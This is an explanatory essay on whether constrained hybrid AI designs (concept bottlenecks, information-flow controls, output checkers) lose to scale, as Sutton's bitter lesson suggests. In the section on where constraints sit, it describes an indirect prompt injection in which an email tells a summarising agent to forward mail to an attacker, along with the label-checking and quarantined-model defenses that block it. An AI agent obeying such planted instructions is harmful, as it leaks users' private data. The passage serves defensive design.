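# The bitter lesson objection to constrained hybrid architectures

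## What a constrained hybrid architecture is

A constrained hybrid architecture is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that joins a learned network to hand-built parts and restricts what may pass between them, so that people can assess what the system does. The bitter lesson objection, named after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, is aimed at these systems, among others. Its proponents claim that, as computing power grows, general methods that learn from data outperform structure that designers impose on a learning system by hand.

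A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from examples. It is nearly always a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable values that training tunes until the outputs fit the data. A structured component is software whose parts have meanings that people fixed in advance, such as a list of named variables, a set of if-then rules, a logic solver or a program interpreter. Research on combining the two is called neurosymbolic AI. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses that term only for approaches that combine neural networks with solvers, logical rules or state-action schemas (descriptions of what an action requires and what it changes).

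Not every hybrid is constrained. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a scheme of six types of hybrid and notes that no single taxonomy is generally accepted. The scheme covers both AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in which a symbolic search uses a neural network as its heuristic, and Logic Tensor Networks, in which designers write logical rules into the training objective to shape the network's weights. Rules that exist only in a training objective influence what the network learns, but they can't block an output once training ends. Commercial software often constrains its models more tightly, without using the academic name. According to *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), mature products typically wrap several learned models in ordinary procedural code, which engineers use to strictly control components whose behaviour is partly random.

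A constrained hybrid architecture has at least one information-flow constraint, a design rule that fixes which information one component may pass to another. The usual alternative is the end-to-end model, a single network trained as a whole from input to output, with no hand-designed interface inside it. For example, an end-to-end model takes in pixels and outputs a diagnosis, and nobody has assigned meanings to the numbers in the layers between.

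### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest small example. Researchers had built similar models to recognise faces and animals by 2009, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues rebuilt these models with modern networks and tested them on naming a bird's species from a photograph and grading the severity of arthritis from a knee x-ray.

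In the bird task, a photograph, X, enters a concept predictor, which is a neural network. It outputs one value for each of 112 concepts, C, which are human-named variables that the model learns to predict, such as "has black wings". Those values then enter a task predictor, which outputs the label Y, one of 200 species. The layer of concepts is a bottleneck because the task predictor never receives the photograph, so everything that decides the output must pass through variables with human names. The knee model has the same structure, with ten clinical concepts (such as bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and calcification) and a four-level severity grade as the output.

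Very little of such an architecture is hand-built. To turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to have as many units as there are concepts and add a penalty for wrong concept values. Everything before and after that layer still learns from data. The designers choose the concepts and allow only the concept values to pass to the later layers.

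Training requires examples that carry both a label and concept annotations, though the finished model needs only the image. There are two losses, a loss being a number that measures error and that training tries to reduce. The concept loss compares each predicted concept with its annotation. The task loss compares the predicted label with the true one. With $g$ for the concept predictor and $f$ for the task predictor, joint training minimises their weighted sum over all training examples $i$ and concepts $j$:

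$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count in training. As it falls towards zero, the named layer becomes an ordinary hidden layer in an end-to-end model. Koh and colleagues also tried training the two parts separately. In the sequential scheme, they trained the concept predictor first, then trained the task predictor on its outputs. In the independent scheme, they trained the task predictor on the true concept values from the annotators instead.

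Suppose a radiologist disagrees with a grade. She can read the ten concept values and might find that the model predicted a bone spur where she sees an image artefact. She can then correct that value and rerun the task predictor without retraining anything. The grade will change if it depended on the spur, so she also learns something about the reason for the original grade.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted values with annotated ones. On the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error (root mean square error, on a grade from 0 to 3) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist was using the model, so this is evidence about the mechanism more than about clinical practice. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic, since the simulation assumes that experts never misidentify a feature and that all birds of a species share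 the same features.

Correction also works only while each predicted value measures the concept it is named after. When Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ too low on the knee task, training favoured the grade over the concepts, and replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate. Of the training schemes, the independent one gave the most accurate grades when all ten concepts were corrected, but slightly less accurate grades than the others when none were.

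A model can appear to have a bottleneck without having one. For example, a network can predict the concepts and the label in parallel from the same image, and a screen can display both. The radiologist would see the same ten named values, but editing them wouldn't change the label, because the network doesn't use them to predict it.

A bottleneck with a side channel falls between these two designs. The side channel is an unlabelled path that carries information past the bottleneck to the output, usually because the named concepts leave out something the task requires. It can restore accuracy, but it may also carry information about the concept that a person is trying to correct.

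### Where a constraint can sit

A bottleneck constrains the inside of a model. The approach has now been extended from small image classifiers to language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with a concept layer just before the step that scores possible output words. They drew up a library of more than 33,000 concepts to train it. Since no list of concepts covers everything in text, the model also has a channel for information the listed concepts don't capture.

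Other designs leave the network unchanged and put the constraint between the model and its tools. This matters most for agents, language models that can call outside functions to read files, search the web or send messages. An agent that reads a stranger's email may treat text in it as a command, and attackers exploit this by planting instructions in the data, which is called indirect prompt injection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker.

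Their system, FIDES, attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. The labels travel with the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that, under the usual rule, anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted, and a text derived from two documents is open only to people who may read both. Before a consequential tool call goes ahead, ordinary code compares the labels with a written policy. A call can pass if the agent chose it in a context free of untrusted data. A call that sends data out can also pass if every recipient may read that data. So the summary can reach a manager with access to the emails, but the code blocks the message to the attacker, whatever the language model outputs.

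A stricter arrangement keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes two language models with conventional software, called the orchestrator, between them. The privileged model plans and uses tools, while untrusted text goes only to the quarantined model, which has no tools. If the task is to email an address on a web page, the quarantined model extracts the address, the orchestrator stores it under a variable name, and the privileged model passes that name to the email function without receiving the address itself.

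Costa and colleagues illustrate the drawback of this constraint with the request "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app". No planner can do that without learning what is on the list, so the design must either relax the constraint or fail the task.

Finally, a constraint can apply to the output. For instance, a language model proposes a mathematical proof, and a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form as an explicit layer that checks, restricts, repairs or rejects what the network proposes. For agents that act in the world, this layer is commonly called a shield. The paper distinguishes it sharply from rewards and penalties during training, which encourage compliance but permit trade-offs, so a future output may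 still break the rule. A checker enforces the rule every time, but only as its designers wrote it and only on what the system perceives, so a shield that forbids a car from driving into pedestrians doesn't protect a pedestrian the cameras miss.

Of these placements, a bottleneck is the most exposed to the bitter lesson objection because it restricts the learned computation itself. A gate or a checker leaves the network free to grow, but it reveals much less about why the network proposed what it did. For example, a proof checker can certify a proof without showing how the model found it.

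### Assessability

These constraints are meant to make a system assessable. Assessability is how well an outsider can tell, from the parts that the design makes visible, why a system acted and how it will act. The forecasting half of this definition resembles a test that Barbiero, Marra and colleagues propose in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025), where a system is interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. Their example is a thermostat with a lost manual. It has a wheel with eight positions and a display on which lower numbers go with a warmer room. After a few tries, the owner can predict whether a setting will leave him comfortable without understanding the electronics. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses a broader term, auditability, for the features and processes that make an AI system possible to audit, which include an organisation's procedures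 as well as the system's design.

Assessability differs from accuracy. A rule that grades every knee as healthy is easy to forecast but useless. An end-to-end model may grade knees better than any rival, yet an outsider may have little besides its past record by which to assess it. The accuracy gap is the difference in task performance between a constrained model and an end-to-end model given the same data and computation. It measures only the performance lost to the constraint. Showing that the constraint provides any assessability requires separate evidence.

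Naming the variables doesn't settle that question either. Barbiero, Marra and colleagues point out that fully checking a system with $n$ yes-or-no variables means trying $2^n$ combinations. For the 112 bird concepts, that is about $5 \times 10^{33}$. That is too many to try, so to predict the model's behaviour, people also need to be able to read the rule that combines the concepts.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of interpretability. A model has *representation interpretability* if its output depends only on interpretable units of information, which in practice are the named concepts. It has *functional interpretability* if it turns those units into an output using a rule a person can read, such as a weighted sum, a logic rule or a small decision tree.

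A model can have either property without the other. Debot and Marra imagine a model that computes its label as a simple weighted sum of the concepts and one unnamed side-channel value. If training has packed the whole answer into the unnamed value, the sum is readable but doesn't explain the label, because the concepts play no part. In the opposite case, the unnamed value is a constant and a neural network combines the concepts. Only named variables then affect the label, but nobody can read how the network combines them. Koh and colleagues' bird model has both properties because it ends in a single linear layer. Their knee model ends in a small neural network, so a radiologist can see which ten values decide the grade but can't read the formula.

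Both properties presuppose that a concept's value carries only the concept's meaning. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) makes this a separate requirement. If the user would call an object round, the model must represent it as round too. The paper also requires that the concepts determine the output and that the user can work through the rules. A rule with a thousand conditions may be well defined, but no human can meaningfully process it.

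### The dispute

Supporters of the objection expect any such requirement to hurt performance more as computation grows. Martin (2025), in a post on his own website, says that the structure people impose on models often limits their ability to use growing computation, and cites the hand-designed image features on which computer vision relied for decades. Defenders give two replies. The first is that the penalty is small or avoidable. *The Standard Interpretable Model* calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design", and Madsen and colleagues, who built the model they measure, report a small penalty that does not grow with scale. The second is to leave the network unconstrained and control only the inputs it receives, the actions it may take and the outputs it may give. Several measurements would help settle the dispute: the size of the accuracy gap,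 whether it widens as models grow, how much of a model's output depends on information that bypasses the named concepts, and whether people can predict a constrained system's behaviour better than an end-to-end system's. Even if a constraint does well on all of these, companies may drop it because rival products without it sell better.

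## The case that imposed structure loses to scale

The bitter lesson began as a claim about the history of AI research. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) bases it on seventy years of work in the field. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. His short essay contains no experiments or mathematics, so its argument depends on the cases he picks and how he explains them.

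### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. The amount of computation a researcher can afford hardly changes during a single project, so one of the few ways she can improve her results in that time is to add her own knowledge of the task. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available.

Sutton's next premise is that the added knowledge always helps in the short term, and that researchers find it satisfying to add. But then the gains level off, and the knowledge begins to hold back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who instead scaled up search and learning. Search means trying many possible courses of action and comparing where they lead, while learning means adjusting a program to fit data or experience. Both can use almost any amount of extra computation.

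The argument depends mainly on the claim that built-in knowledge holds back progress. If the knowledge merely stopped helping, a researcher could leave it in and add computation on top. Sutton concedes that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but says that in practice they tend to, because researchers have limited time, they grow attached to one approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale. The last reason bears most directly on constrained architectures, since it is the only one about the systems rather than the researchers who build them.

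Sutton also concludes from the history that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so designers should stop building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects or symmetries. He thinks they should build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

### The four cases

Most computer chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Sutton credits the win to massive, deep search on special hardware. His account leaves out how much chess knowledge Deep Blue contained. Michael Nielsen, who calls himself an interested outsider, points out in his notes on the essay that the machine evaluated about 200 million positions a second at its peak, but used roughly 8,000 features to do so, many of them based on expert knowledge. One feature applied to a rook on the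 same file (a column of the board) as a pawn that might be able to capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue gave such a rook about half the credit it gave a rook on an open file, and its designers considered this feature critical in the second game of the match.

Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, was a hybrid. A cleaner example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which two decades later started from the rules alone and learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he admits he has no evidence.

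Go followed the same course about twenty years after chess. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge or special features of the game so their programs could search less. Sutton says those efforts proved irrelevant, or worse, once programs searched effectively at scale. Self-play also mattered, because it let programs learn a value function, an estimate of how likely a position is to lead to a win.

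In the 1970s, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a sequence of unobserved states and estimate the probabilities from recordings. The statistical systems won. Rogers (2026) quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek's joke that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Deep learning later replaced much of what remained of the hand-built knowledge.

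In computer vision, early systems looked for edges or for generalised cylinders (solid shapes made by sweeping a cross-section along an axis). Later ones used SIFT features, hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image. Sutton says the field has replaced all of this with deep networks that build in only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. His critics came to focus mainly on the convolution and invariance that these networks still build in.

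The four cases fit the pattern, but Sutton chose them, and he doesn't count the cases that went the other way. Nielsen points out that programmers still program operating systems and pocket calculators by hand, and that in integer factorisation, better algorithms that came from human understanding have contributed far more than faster chips. He thinks that dismissing these examples because they aren't AI problems risks defining AI as whatever hand-built methods do badly.

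### From added knowledge to added limits

In all four cases, people added knowledge because they wanted better performance. A chess programmer who encodes the value of a rook expects to win more games. If a program without that rule wins more, the rule no longer serves a purpose. The designer of a concept bottleneck instead wants a radiologist to be able to read and correct the values behind a grade, and the bottleneck can still allow this after a rival model has become more accurate. Sutton's history therefore can't show that such a constraint has failed to serve its purpose. At most, it gives a reason to expect that the constraint will reduce accuracy, and that the loss will matter more over time.

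Even that requires a premise missing from Sutton's essay, that restricting what a system can learn hurts its performance relatively more as models improve. The case for this premise is clearest for a concept bottleneck. A list of 112 bird concepts is a human theory of what matters in a photograph of a bird, which is the kind of thing Sutton advises against building in. It is also a stricter limit than a feature in a chess program. Deep Blue could partly make up for a badly chosen feature by searching deeper, but a task predictor that receives only the concepts cannot recover what they omit.

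Suppose 6% of the photographs show one of two species, in equal numbers, and the two species have the same value for every concept. The task predictor has to guess between them, so it mislabels half of these photographs, or 3% of the total. More data and computation can't reduce that error while the list of concepts stays the same and each value carries only its concept's meaning. An end-to-end model can learn to separate the species by a mark that isn't on the list. A weak end-to-end model would probably confuse them too, so the accuracy gap might be close to zero at first and grow only as that model improved.

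The simplest version of the argument treats the penalty as fixed from the start. Let $E$ be the end-to-end model's error rate and $B$ the error that the bottleneck adds. The constrained model's error is then $E + B$, and its ratio to the rival's is

$$\frac{E+B}{E} = 1 + \frac{B}{E}.$$

As $E$ falls towards zero, the ratio grows without limit. The table compares a fixed penalty of 3 percentage points with a penalty that is always 15% of the rival's error.

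| End-to-end error | Constrained error, fixed penalty | Ratio | Constrained error, proportional penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 1.15 | 23% | 1.15 |
| 10% | 13% | 1.3 | 11.5% | 1.15 |
| 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 5.75% | 1.15 |
| 2% | 5% | 2.5 | 2.3% | 1.15 |
| 1% | 4% | 4 | 1.15% | 1.15 |

With the fixed penalty, a constraint that looks minor when the rival errs on 20% of cases gives the system two and a half times the rival's errors when the rival errs on 2%. With the proportional penalty, the ratio between the two error rates stays constant. So the extra premise holds only if $B$ shrinks more slowly than $E$, which the arithmetic can't settle. Designers can reduce $B$ by adding concepts, but finding out how far this keeps pace with the rival's improvement requires measuring models of different sizes.

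Whether the ratio of error rates is the right measure depends on how the system is used. With a fixed penalty, the accuracy gap is three points in every row. A hospital that counts wrong grades therefore always sees 30 extra mistakes per thousand x-rays, and may accept them in exchange for being able to correct the model. The ratio matters more when a single mistake ruins a long task. If errors are independent, a system with a 2% chance of error at each step makes its first error at step 50 on average, while one with a 5% chance makes it at step 20. With error rates of 20% and 23%, both systems fail around step 4 or 5, so the constraint makes little difference.

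### The structure that survived

If every restriction did more harm as systems scaled, successful systems should contain very few of them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* about a week after Sutton's essay appeared, and his first example was convolution. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so a feature learned in one corner is recognised in all of them. People built this in because objects can appear anywhere in an image. Brooks says that training a network to learn it from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

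Convolution proved less permanent than this suggests. Nottingham, in *The Bitter Lesson six years on*, points to the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020. It divides an image into patches and relates each patch to every other, with no built-in rule that neighbouring pixels matter most. It achieved the best results of the time once its designers trained it on more than 300 million images. Brooks was right that convolution greatly reduces what a network has to learn, but this mattered less once enough images were available. The design still has some hand-built structure, since people chose to divide the image into squares.

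Some researchers expect the remaining structure to disappear too. *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* cites Vincent Sitzmann's prediction that learned representations will replace even explicit camera poses, the coordinates that record a camera's position and direction. This prediction concerns one of the best-founded assumptions in computer vision and goes well beyond what the Vision Transformer showed.

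Physics provides better evidence for lasting structure. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems, such as lattice field theory (which approximates space and time by a grid), are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when designers enforce the known symmetries. Cranmer tentatively suspects that learning without them takes exponentially more data and computation. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agrees, and adds that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This conflicts with Sutton's advice, which lists symmetries among the things not to build in.

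Tree search has also survived, though it supports Sutton more than his critics. It is a hand-designed procedure for looking ahead through possible moves, and AlphaZero uses it alongside a learned network. But it doesn't encode which moves are good, and it works better with more computation, which is why Sutton counts search as one of the two general methods. His lesson leaves room for human design. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that AI needs "fancy algorithms" and that the question is whether they scale with computation.

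A reader's comment under Brooks's post offers a useful test for which imposed structures hold up at scale. The commenter writes that the trick is to encode knowledge so that it "constrains incorrect solutions but not correct solutions", and that it isn't obvious how to do this. An exact symmetry passes because no correct answer in the physics problem breaks it, and a proof checker passes because it rejects only faulty proofs. Convolution mostly passes, since a woodpecker is still a woodpecker in the corner of the photograph. A bottleneck fails whenever its list omits something the right answer depends on, as with the two species above.

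The surviving restrictions therefore suggest that the extra premise is too general. Restricting what a system can learn doesn't always become a greater disadvantage as models improve, because some restrictions remove only wrong answers. The evidence better fits a narrower premise, that a restriction becomes a greater disadvantage when it excludes correct solutions that a better model would have found. Lists of human-named concepts run that risk, because nobody can prove that a list is complete in the way a physicist can prove that a symmetry holds.

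### Data, cost and timing

Sutton's essay is about computation and hardly mentions data. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling addressed this gap in an April 2019 reply, calling the bias-variance trade-off the most fundamental lesson of the field (quoted in Clark 2019, *Import AI 143*). A model with few built-in assumptions can fit almost any pattern, so when examples are scarce it also fits the noise in its sample. This error is called variance, and it shrinks as data grows. Strong assumptions reduce variance, but if they are slightly wrong they introduce bias, an error that more data doesn't remove.

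This gives a mechanism for the pattern in Sutton's history, where built-in knowledge helps at first, then levels off, and then loses to general methods. In an invented example, a model with built-in knowledge has an error of $3 + 200/n$ percent after $n$ thousand training examples, and a general model has an error of $800/n$ percent. The 3 is bias and plays the same role as $B$. At 40,000 examples, the knowledge-based model errs on 8% of cases and the general model on 20%. At 200,000, both err on 4%. At 400,000, the knowledge-based model errs on 3.5% and the general model on 2%.

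But the models need more data to reach the crossing point, and data doesn't get cheaper the way chips do. If only 100,000 examples exist, the general model never catches up. Welling gave the example of self-driving cars, where he thought computation alone wouldn't solve most problems and designers would have to build in stronger assumptions, such as some of the physics of the world. Den Hengst similarly argued in a short 2019 post that the data useful for some tasks may have natural limits, though he accepted that Sutton's argument may hold over decades.

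The objection to constrained architectures is therefore weakest in fields with little data. Medicine is often such a field, but a concept bottleneck doesn't automatically help there, because its training examples need concept annotations as well as labels. It helps only if the named concepts make the task enough easier to learn to justify the extra annotation.

Brooks also argues that learning from data moves human ingenuity into the training sets, labels, network design and chips rather than removing it. He gives the example of a network for autonomous driving that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. An engineer could build in a stage that recovers the true colours of objects, or people could collect and label enough images for the network to learn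 to do so. Brooks regards both as building knowledge in, and says that a fair comparison has to include the total cost of each.

This is a good reply to the idea that general methods don't need people. It is a weaker defense of bottlenecks, because a fixed list of concepts restricts what a network can represent, while knowledge supplied through more images doesn't. Defenders of constraints can still use Brooks's principle that accuracy and computation aren't all that matters. He also counts human effort, electricity and carbon emissions, and they would add errors that nobody could trace or correct.

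Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper. He reported that some chip designers saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. He also noted that a self-driving car's computers need about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20. Nielsen agreed that progress was slowing but guessed that computation per dollar might still increase a millionfold over the next few decades. He also expected organisations to spend far more on training, which would strengthen the bitter lesson even without cheaper chips.

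Nielsen's main complaint was that Sutton says general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, which could mean in five years or in a hundred. Deep Blue's mixture of search and chess knowledge was the right design in 1997 even though AlphaZero's approach later surpassed it. Someone choosing a system to grade x-rays next year needs to know which design is better over that system's working life, and Sutton's essay gives no way to work that out.

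### Whether language models follow the lesson

Sutton isn't sure that large language models are the bitter lesson's greatest success, though they appear to be, since much of their progress has come from training bigger networks on more text. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the question with him in *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, he answered that language models clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, because people wrote the text they learn from. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another approach that relied on human knowledge and was eventually surpassed.

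ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* argues that scaling has made language models more dependent on handcrafted knowledge and has left researchers with less control over it. Sutton's essay is about what researchers build into a system, and it leaves open what enters through the training data. A chess or Go program can generate as much data as it needs by playing, but people have to write text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it.

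Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that nothing in principle makes this a bad idea, but that starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" in practice. He thinks people become locked into the approach, but says he is speculating about why. Patel later restated the worry in *Thoughts on Sutton*, writing that human data is hard to increase, so a method that can learn only from it can't make full use of growing computation. The research group Epoch AI projects that developers will use up the stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032, according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix ...*.

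By the time of the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton had settled on calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They made enormous scaling possible, but he suspects their reliance on human text will eventually hold them back. He also said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and blamed their long conflict on researchers who wanted existing knowledge to win.

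None of this is about information-flow constraints, but it helps distinguish using human knowledge as data from using it as a constraint, which the objection tends to conflate. A language model absorbs a vast amount of human knowledge as data, and the network can combine it in any way that lowers its loss. A concept bottleneck contains far less human knowledge but makes every decision pass through it. The success of language models suggests that human knowledge and scale can work together for a long time when the knowledge doesn't limit what the network can represent, but it is little evidence of how much would be lost by imposing such a limit. Sutton doesn't treat his lesson as a law that could settle that question. When Patel asked whether it would still apply once machines could do AI research, Sutton called it an empirical observation about seventy years of history, which needn't hold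 for the next seventy.

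## The case that constraints cost little and are worth their cost

Sutton took his cases from chess, Go, speech and vision. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, came to nearly the opposite view while predicting electrical failures in New York City's manholes from dispatchers' typed notes and cable records going back to the nineteenth century. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reports that the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The larger gains came when the team read a simple model, noticed something wrong with the data or with an assumption, and fixed it.

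Rudin calls it a myth that a model must lose accuracy to become interpretable. By "interpretable" she usually means that the model's designers have constrained its form so that people can follow it. Most of her examples are rule lists and scorecards, which aren't hybrids, but her claim bears directly on the bitter lesson objection, which depends on the assumption that limiting what a model may compute makes it less accurate.

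### Many models fit equally well

Rudin's explanation starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that very different models often fit the same dataset about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains all models whose accuracy is within some chosen margin of the best. Rudin argues that when this set is large, it often includes at least one model that people can read.

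A large set could still consist entirely of unreadable models, so the argument needs another assumption. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, assume that every complex model has a simpler one within a distance $\delta$ of it in function space. If the Rashomon set has room for four balls of radius $\delta$ that don't overlap, each ball contains a simpler model, so the set contains at least four. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) develops the formal version. The assumption is plausible for decision trees, since a shallow tree can often approximate a deeper one. It is much less obvious that a rule over 112 named concepts can approximate what a network does with a photograph.

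The best example comes from a dataset that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition. Entrants had to predict from 23 facts about a person's credit history whether that person would default on a loan. FICO told them to build a black box and explain it afterwards, because the organisers didn't expect a readable model to do as well. Rudin and colleagues compared several kinds of model on this data. An eight-layer neural network was right in 72.2% of cases, boosted trees (a large collection of decision trees) in 72.3%, and a readable additive model, which Rudin had helped to develop, in 73.8%. A single decision tree with seven leaves, which an algorithm found in 8.1 seconds, reached about 72%.

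The first three figures show no visible advantage for the black boxes. They don't show that the readable model is better either, because their uncertainty is about two percentage points. Despite the similar results, the boosted trees relied much more on one variable, an external estimate of the person's risk. Scrambling it raised their loss by 18%, but raised the additive model's by only 1%.

### Why tables suit the argument

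This works best when the outcome is noisy. Of two people with identical credit records, one may repay and the other default, and no model given only those records can predict both correctly. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how noise favours simple models. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from sample to sample, which makes overfitting easier. An analyst who notices the overfitting switches to a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class is close to the best available.

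Noise also blocks the mechanism behind the bitter lesson. In the earlier arithmetic, a fixed penalty $B$ became a serious handicap because the end-to-end model's error $E$ kept falling towards zero. On the FICO data, $E$ is about 27%. If that is close to the lowest error the data allow, a constraint that adds one percentage point multiplies the errors by only 1.04, and more computation won't change this.

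Rudin accepts that other fields are different. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), she points out that a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so its label isn't random, and she says this is why enormously complex neural networks now dominate vision and language. Her 2018 paper was more hopeful about images. It describes networks that compare parts of a photograph with prototypes, such as the typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities. She reports that these were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. But training picks the prototypes, so this design constrains the form of the reasoning without limiting it to concepts that people listed in advance.

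The FICO comparison also can't measure what a bottleneck loses when it reduces raw data to named variables, because every model in it received the same 23 columns, which people had already chosen and named. Barbiero and colleagues similarly point out that traditional readable models assume their inputs already match human concepts. That assumption usually fails for images and text, so defenders of constraints need a different argument there.

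### The Standard Interpretable Model

The Standard Interpretable Model, a theory by Barbiero and colleagues, starts from what a user needs and derives the design from that. Its three premises are, in brief, that the concepts have shared meanings, that they determine the output, and that the user can work through the rule. Barbiero and colleagues restate each premise as a condition on what happens when the input changes.

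For the knee model, the conditions would be roughly these. If a change to the x-ray makes a radiologist see a larger bone spur, the model's value for bone spurs must rise. If a change leaves all ten concept values the same, the grade must not change. The rule from concepts to grade must belong to a family she can handle, such as weighted sums.

Each condition becomes a quantity that equals zero when the model satisfies it. For the requirement that concepts fix the output, the quantity is

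$$1 - \frac{\lVert Q_c^\top Q_f \rVert_F^2}{\operatorname{rank}(\nabla_z f)}.$$

Here $Q_c$ describes the directions in which a small change to the input $z$ changes the concepts, and $Q_f$ the directions in which it changes the output $f$. The fraction measures how much of $Q_f$ lies within $Q_c$. If the output responds only to changes that also affect the concepts, the fraction is 1 and the whole quantity is 0. The corresponding test for the weighted-sum rule is whether the second derivative of the output with respect to the concepts is zero.

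A designer can add these quantities to the training loss as penalties or build the conditions into the architecture. In small controlled tests, Barbiero and colleagues found that penalties made the conditions hold only approximately, and only on data like the training data, while conditions built into the architecture held for every input. An ordinary concept bottleneck's architecture already ensures that the concepts determine the output.

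None of this makes a bottleneck free. Barbiero and colleagues accept that

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \le I(Y;C) \le I(Y;Z),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $Y$ is the right answer, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, $C$ the concepts and $Z$ the full input. The concepts can't reveal more about the answer than the input does, and they usually reveal less. This is the same loss as in the example of the two species that share every listed concept.

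They recover the lost information with a side channel, which they call a residual. The simplest version is

$$f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z),$$

where $F$ is the readable rule over the concepts and $r$ is an unrestricted network. Two further requirements protect the readable part. Under isolation, $F$ trains on its own loss, $r$ learns to correct whatever $F$ gets wrong, and nothing $r$ learns can alter $F$. Under consistency, changing a concept by hand shifts the full model's score by the same amount as it shifts the score from $F$ alone. The full model can then be as accurate as an unconstrained network, while $F$ remains exactly what it would have been without the side channel. This is the basis for their claim that the trade-off is an artefact of model design.

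The argument shows that an accurate model can contain a readable one, but not that the accurate model's output is readable. Suppose the concepts contribute 2 to the score for a severe grade and the side channel contributes −5. The radiologist can predict that deleting a bone spur will lower the score by 0.5, but she can't explain why the score is −3. Barbiero and colleagues list this design as meeting the requirement that concepts determine the output, but by their own definition it does so only with the side channel switched off. The trade-off remains, because the model loses less accuracy but its output is harder to assess.

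### The language-model experiment

Barbiero and colleagues tested the theory by training five small language models from scratch, using text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. All five had the same four-layer core, modelled on GPT-2, and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One was an ordinary opaque model. The other four used 623 concepts, which an automated pipeline had extracted from the text, and a linear layer that turned concept values into scores for the next token.

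The main measure was perplexity on text the models hadn't trained on. A perplexity of 10 means a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among ten. Barbiero and colleagues also measured how much the predictions changed when they changed a concept by hand.

| Design | Parameters | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 4.21 million | Lowest | Not applicable |
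| Concepts only | 4.92 million | More than 10 times the opaque model's | Largest |
| Unrestricted side channel | 9.78 million | Within a small factor of the opaque model's | About a third of the concepts-only effect |
| Isolated and consistent side channel | 6.02 million | Lowest of the four concept designs | About twice that of the unrestricted design |
| Design modelled on Steerling-8B | 6.07 million | Within a small factor of the opaque model's | Smallest, though the method of changing concepts differed |

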